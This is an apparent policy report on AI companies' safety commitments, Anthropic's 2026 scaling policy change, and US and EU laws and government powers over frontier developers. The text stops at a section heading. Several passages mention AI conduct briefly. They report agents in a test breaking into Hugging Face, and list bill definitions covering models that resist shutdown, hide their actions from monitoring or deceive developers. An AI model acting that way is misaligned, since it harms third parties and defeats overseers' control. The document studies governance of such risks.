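Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has no such commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

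Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a safety "roadmap" that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. The harder measures are now mostly recommendations to the industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give the example of security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, which Anthropic had previously committed to reaching at higher levels of capability. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

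Besides the ambiguous thresholds, Anthropic blamed a political climate that had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to build some safeguards alone, citing a RAND report which found that the highest standard of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

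The policy's main argument is about competition. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor.

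Anthropic also acknowledged that no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice, much as a company in an assurance game breaks its promise first when it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to be acting in good faith.

Williams and Freund report another reason, which concerns honesty inside the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict promise can therefore weaken the tests it depends on, at least when the company that bears the consequences of a bad result also decides what the result is.

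It's hard to tell from these explanations whether Anthropic is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. The company says it would accept more restraint if its rivals did too, which is what a company in an assurance game would want. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same thing, because it also gains when others hold back. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described pausing internal training and holding back a model to meet its safety standards, which a company in a strict one-round prisoner's dilemma would not do.

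### Promises tied to what rivals do

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened from version to version. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did this, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

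OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

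Clauses like these can support cooperation. A company that might otherwise promise nothing can promise restraint without fear of being the only one to show it. And if rivals know that their own recklessness will free everyone else from their promises, they have a reason to be careful, as in the repeated game. But this only works if companies can see one another's safeguards. OpenAI's clause at least depends on a rival's release, which everyone can see. Anthropic's older clause could also apply when a rival was only "about to" pass a threshold, which leaves far more room for rumour and wishful thinking.

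A deeper problem with the argument about adding little to the risk is that two companies can both make it truthfully while adding much more risk between them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is zero if neither company releases an unsafe model, 10 per cent if one does, and 11 per cent if both do. Each release adds only one percentage point given the other, but the two together add 11. A check on whether one company's adjustment "meaningfully" raises the overall risk could therefore approve both.

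Anthropic's new policy offers some protection against this. When the company relies heavily on such reasoning, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. These steps make the reasoning visible, but they don't stop two companies from using each other as an excuse.

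An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors, and Anthropic kept an appendix of that name in its July 2026 revision. The February text covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
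- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match their overall reduction in risk, and will delay if it has to.
- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had none. It now starts with weaker ones and raises them if its rivals do, or if it is clearly ahead. The change matters most when nobody has good information. If two cautious companies could not see each other's safeguards, the old rule would lead both to keep the stronger safeguards, because neither would have evidence that the other lacked them.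 Under the new rule, both would wait for evidence they could not get, and each would end up with weaker safeguards than it wanted. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of the three situations applies.

### A broken promise or a more honest one?

Critics of the change mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic nevertheless broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a sceptic that the policy set out very clearly when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic staff telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thinks Anthropic should never have published the policy and was right to abandon it, but should still be held accountable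 for breaking it.

In an assurance game, each company's behaviour depends on how much it believes the others, and a company that drops one promise makes its next one less believable. Mowshowitz expects the change to make coordination harder, both among AI companies and between them and governments. One of Williams and Freund's worries is that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

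Williams and Freund were fairly negative about the change at first but came round to it. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they prefer. They admit that this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. This worries them less because they never thought a pause was likely. But even a small chance of a pause had some value, as long as no government was relying on it.

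They also argue that if no company can solve the problem alone, as Anthropic says, then Anthropic should be pushing harder for binding rules than it has so far. It could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, which would cost relatively little whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic's change was a defection in the sense used here, since the company left a shared restraint expecting that others would not keep it. The Seoul commitments made no exception for reckless rivals, although they left companies room to change their approach. The change was also more honest than leaving in place a promise the company did not expect to honour. A government has lost a restraint it may have been relying on, but it found out before the restraint was needed. Even Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for the early notice.

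Mengesha considers Anthropic's older clause the right kind of mechanism because it was conditional and public, but notes that it could only relax the company's safeguards. The new appendix can also tighten them, but only if someone establishes what all the relevant competitors are doing, and companies are unlikely to open their unreleased models and security systems to one another. An inspector with access to every company could supply the evidence. Without one, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors may never take effect, even if they are all as careful as Anthropic would like.

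## Which laws apply when a promise fails, and what do they miss?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a company's most capable models, test them itself and fine a company that refuses. American officials don't have these powers yet, so they have to rely on state laws about published safety policies and on an old federal ban on deceiving customers.

The table lists the binding rules most directly relevant to a broken safety promise, as of 4 December 2026. An "operation" is a single calculation, and the number of operations measures how much computing power was used to train a model.

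| Rule | Who is covered | What it requires | Who can act | How fast companies must report | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ operations | Test for and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | European Commission | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible only since 2 August 2026 |
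| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | State attorney general | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; a watchdog complained in February |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same duties | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
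| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same companies | Much the same duties, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | State attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most companies that sell to Americans | Do not deceive customers | Federal Trade Commission | No duty to report | Usually no fine at first; about $53,000 for each violation of a later order | $5 billion from Facebook in 2019 |

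The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws and carries the largest fines. It applies wherever the company is based and whether or not it has promised anything. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and most of the leading American companies signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements another way. If a company does not comply, the Commission can tell it to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing.

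The Act works slowly, however. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has no deadline for finishing an investigation, and its competition cases against technology companies have often taken years.

### How a state law can make a promise binding

California's law instead starts from what companies write about themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report on their new models, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires them to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The law protects employees who report problems, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*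 (2025).

California's SB 53 is most useful against broken promises because it requires a large developer to follow its safety framework as well as publish it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore makes formerly voluntary promises legally enforceable, but only if a company puts them in that framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance document for California and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

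An early complaint showed how much depends on the wording of a commitment. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

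SB 53 does little about promises that a company withdraws or never makes. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also chooses its own danger thresholds, so it can comply by following weak rules. Amendments recorded by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee weakened the bill by reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Losing control of a model, for example, is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Two other California laws that began to apply in 2026 cover summaries of training data and the labelling of AI-made content, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

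New York and Illinois adopted most of California's design, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state model. Companies in Illinois will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

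The Illinois audit has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from documentation to independent verification. But it is a compliance audit, so the auditor will report whether a company followed its own rules. That could catch a company that ignores a promise, but not one whose promises are too weak.

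### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. This applies even if no law required the company to make the statement, so the FTC can in principle enforce a voluntary promise. It has often done this with promises about privacy. Facebook, for example, told users that they could keep their information private and then shared some of it anyway. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order forbidding further deception, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

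The seven-year gap between the order and the fine is typical of this power. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, which normally lasts 20 years, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. This is a poor way to stop a dangerous release, though an existing order could make it much more expensive for a company to break its next promise.

AI safety promises are also harder for the FTC to enforce than privacy promises. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. That is plausible for a bank that chose a model because its developer promised strong security, but less so for someone using a free chatbot. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is also no longer misleading anyone about it. The FTC has its best case against a company that still advertises a safeguard it has stopped using.

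### What Congress is considering

Three federal proposals would go further, but Congress had passed none of them by 4 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

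Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes cases where a model interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. After determining that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

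Because the order can come only after an incident, the bill would not help a government respond to a broken if-then commitment. If a company's own tests showed that a model could coach a bioterrorist, and the company released it anyway, the Secretary would have no power to intervene until an incident occurred.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would cover that case better. It would place heavier duties on larger developers:

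- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish and follow a safety framework that met minimum federal requirements. An outside auditor would check every year whether it had followed the framework.
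- A developer that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves the verifier much room for judgement. The verifier could see unredacted records and would report to the government at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill forbids conflicts of interest, but the verifier's independence is uncertain because the developer would choose and pay it. In most cases, nobody could sue the verifier for missing a danger.

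The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would affect the emergency powers presidents already claim.

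Senators were working on a third proposal in September. It would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the talks. At that point, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would hold.

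### Should federal rules replace state ones?

The main dispute over these bills is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration has since tried other methods. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

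The FTC joined in that July, when it asked for comments on a policy statement saying that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these measures is an Act of Congress, and by late November no court had endorsed the theory behind them.

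In a March 2026 proposal to Congress, which AGORA reproduces as the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, the administration argues that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. The administration wants one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones". Businesses make a similar argument about cost. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel in December that inconsistent rules burden small companies most. He noted that some states require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may use to do it.

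His association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes would follow.

Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the same panel that states can try different approaches for Congress to build on. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could add to.

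The complaint about fifty different rulebooks is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. California, New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, and most of their duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Schruers's best example concerns age checks, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect children. The national security argument is stronger. A model trained in one state is available in all of them, and state attorneys general have no classified intelligence about threats and usually lack a staff of AI specialists.

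As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from one of the bill's two lead sponsors, names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. An earlier draft would have preempted state laws for three years, but in the July version preemption has no end date. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

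That version would also leave a gap between state and federal rules. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, but companies would not have to publish federal frameworks or hire auditors for a year, and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. For several months, states could not enforce their own rules, the federal ones would not yet have replaced them, and the government would have little besides companies' voluntary promises to rely on.

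On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revised outline that would instead make federal law a floor, so stricter state laws would survive and weaker ones would give way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A floor would avoid most of the timing problem, but courts would have to decide which laws are stricter. For example, a state law might set a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but a smaller fine for missing it.

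### Would any of these rules have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and the model involved was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The incident is a useful test of the rules because OpenAI was testing its own unreleased model and harmed a business that was not its customer. The table shows how each rule would have treated the incident if it had been in force.

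| Rule | Does it cover internal testing? | Does it cover an unreleased model? | Does it cover harm to another company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generally no | Generally no | Yes, if the harm is serious |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Rarely, unless people are hurt or damage exceeds $1 billion |
| New York and Illinois laws | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
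| FTC Act | Only if the company misled customers about it | Only if the company misled customers about it | Only indirectly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Excluded, but the limits are arguable | Unclear | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the incident counts as loss of control |
| Senate draft | Unknown | The blocking power applies to releases | The duty of care concerns catastrophes |

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. It does apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that means planned trials outside the laboratory, not agents reaching the real world unplanned. The Commission would have more power if OpenAI later offered the same model in the EU. OpenAI would then have to deal with the risks that the break-in revealed.

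California's law covers unreleased models, but the break-in would probably not have counted as a critical incident unless it injured someone or contributed to damage above $1 billion. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to produce such deception, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously that kind of evaluation. OpenAI might therefore have had to file a report if the agents had hidden what they were doing from the company. The attorney general could also ask whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, which seems the most promising approach.

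The FTC would be concerned less with the break-in than with what OpenAI had told its customers about containing such tests. Hugging Face, the victim, could sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless and that this caused its losses. The main federal computer crime law punishes people who break into systems intentionally, so it would be hard to apply if nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face.

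Broadband Breakfast questioned whether the Kill Switch bill would cover the incident, because the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Whether that wording excludes this case depends on when a test ends. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so government lawyers could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the evaluation was still running, and that "other structured testing" need not happen in a controlled environment. A company with a strong argument that it is exempt might well not report.

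The bill's text leaves it unclear whether unreleased systems are covered, although the same article states that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. By definition, a covered company must offer the technology to others, but a covered system only has to have cost enough to develop. OpenAI would qualify through the products it already sells, and its unreleased model could then be covered too. But the definition of a company refers to "such technology", which a court might read as limiting the whole bill to products on sale.

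The bill's drafting stamp is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters were probably not thinking of this case. A short amendment could settle the matter by covering any test in which a model reaches systems whose owners did not agree to have them tested. It would also cover Anthropic's four cases, which began in test environments too.

The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, the day after the disclosure, and one of its sponsors cited the incident in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The bill would require a report whenever a developer lost control of a frontier model, with no minimum level of harm and no exception for tests. OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident within 72 hours, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company might claim that it never lost control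 because it could have stopped its agents at any time. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

### Are the fines large enough?

Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual turnover has promised not to release a model until its safeguards are ready, which will take another four weeks. If it breaks the promise, the largest possible EU fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.2 billion. Four weeks' revenue is about $3.1 billion. If keeping the promise meant losing all that revenue, the company would lose less money by releasing the model and paying the fine, even if the Commission was certain to catch it.

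But a delay costs much less than the revenue earned in the same period. The company's older models stay on sale, some customers buy the new one later, and a model that isn't running uses no computing power. If the new model would have increased sales by 10 per cent, a four-week delay would cost about $308 million in revenue. If running the model and other expenses would have used up half of that, the lost profit is $154 million. A $1.2 billion fine outweighs this if the company thinks it has more than a 13 per cent chance of paying it.

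Competition can push the cost back up. If a rival launches during those four weeks and takes 5 per cent of the company's business for a year, the company loses another $2 billion in revenue, or $1 billion in profit at the same margin. The fine would then deter the company only if it saw at least a 96 per cent chance of paying it. The same fine can therefore be more than enough to deter a company with a comfortable lead but almost useless in a close race, where governments most need it.

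The state penalties are too small in either case. A single $1 million fine is less than 1 per cent of even the lower estimate, and $3 million is about 2 per cent. Over four weeks, the maximum fine for defying an emergency order would reach $280 million under the FRONTIER Act and $560 million under the Kill Switch Act. A company could hardly hide that it was defying a public order. Both fines exceed the cost of an ordinary delay, but even the larger is less than half of the $1.15 billion at stake in the close race.

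Reporting duties and audits raise the chance of detection, and could push it above 13 per cent, the point at which the expected EU fine exceeds the cost of an ordinary delay. Prison sentences are harder to treat as a business expense, because executives cannot pass them on to shareholders.

An order to withdraw the model could do more than any of these fines, because it takes away the sales that the company broke its promise to win. It works equally well whether those sales are worth $154 million or ten times as much, so officials don't have to estimate what a delay would have cost the company. But it has to come before the company has earned most of the money or the model has done most of its harm. It also has little effect once a company has published a model's weights, since nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

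## What happens when a government coerces an AI company?

Governments can put heavy pressure on an AI company without any law about AI. They can stop buying from it, label it a security risk, order it to serve them first, or restrict its exports. In 2026 the US government took or threatened all four actions against Anthropic, and its aim was never to hold the company to a safety promise. Most of these powers work much faster than a fine under an AI law, but officials can use them to remove a company's safeguards as easily as to enforce them.

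### Powers that need no AI law

The powers in this table are American, except for the last one.

| Power | Legal test | What it could do | How fast | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing | The agency prefers another product or other terms | End sales to that agency, or make safeguards a condition of buying | Days to months | Claim money under the contract; courts rarely make an agency keep buying |
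| Supply chain designation, section 3252 | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Keep the company's products out of those systems | At once, after consultation, written findings and notice to Congress | Sue in a federal district court |
| Supply chain designation, section 4713 | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate the product | Keep the products out of an agency's contracts | After notice and a chance to reply, or at once if urgent | Petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
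| Defense Production Act | National defence requires the order | Make a company accept government contracts and fill them first | Days to weeks | Refuse on limited grounds, or sue |
| Emergency economic powers | The President declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Block dealings with foreign people, companies or governments | The same day | Sue |
| Export controls | Foreign access would harm national security or foreign policy | Require a licence before foreigners can use a technology | The same day, by letter | Apply for a licence or negotiate; the law rules out most ordinary court review |
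| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency threatens serious damage, the need is urgent, and existing law may not be enough | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do | Hours | Ask a court to strike the regulations down |

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is the hardest of the government's powers to predict. President Biden used its information-gathering power in 2023 to order companies to report safety test results for their largest models. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president might go further and direct so much computing power to a government project that companies could no longer train frontier models. She writes that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but that lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.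 The Act's regulations also let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, so a case could depend on whether a model with fewer limits counts as a different product. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so planners should check that the part they are counting on is still in force.

The emergency economic powers are poorly suited to a safety failure at home. They require a foreign threat, and an American company whose own tests show that its model is dangerous may not present one. The law also protects the exchange of information across borders, which is partly why federal judges blocked President Trump's orders against TikTok in 2020.

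British ministers can use emergency powers when an emergency has begun or is about to begin. Their regulations lapse a week after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. Ministers didn't use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic. The powers also don't apply abroad, so if a dangerous model were running in an American data centre, ministers could do little except cut off British access to it.

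### How an export letter took Claude Fable 5 offline

Export controls produced the fastest result of 2026. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company to put that model and its sibling, Claude Mythos 5, under export controls. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. The Commerce Department feared that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) relays accounts of the letter from Axios and Reuters.

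Anthropic then disabled access to the models worldwide and sent technical staff to work with the department on restoring it. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. The letter did not cover American users, but Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign nationals. The rule about foreign access therefore had roughly the effect of a recall, which no American AI law yet provides for.

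### The dispute over military use

Anthropic's dispute with the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, lasted much longer. Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

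In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. The department held that military decisions belong to the government and that no vendor should have a veto over lawful operations.

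Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It's hard to see how one company could be both a danger to the military's systems and essential to them.

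Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

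More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they feared being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, and did so on 9 March. On 26 March, 27 days after the President's order, the California court suspended the measures challenged there. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, although it expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The United States was fighting Iran at the time, and the judges did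 not want to manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

In its final ruling on 27 August, the California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The department had first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that the company had no access to models it had already delivered, the department argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". The court also found no legal basis for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, though it left the department free to choose another supplier.

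On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Section 4713, which covers a risk from "any person", requires no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. The majority cited Claude's refusal to help some researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that its terms of use did not allow a possible military operation. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, requires malicious intent. The majority also excused the department's failure to follow required procedures as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

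The two rulings conflict less over the law than over the facts. The statutes are worded differently, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive. But the California judge found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court saw no connection to those statements and attributed the action to the failed contract talks. Companies that believe the judge's account will conclude that they should keep quiet about their disagreements with the government, while those that believe the appeals court's will conclude that they can say what they like as long as they sign the government's contracts.

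Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not decided as of 20 November. Until it does, the section 4713 designation remains in force, and contractors must remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The California injunction against the wider measures also stands.

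A company that expects to win in court still has to survive until the ruling. The government went from an ultimatum to a penalty in three days, while Anthropic won a final ruling on one designation after six months and lost on the other after nearly seven.

### The same powers can add or remove safeguards

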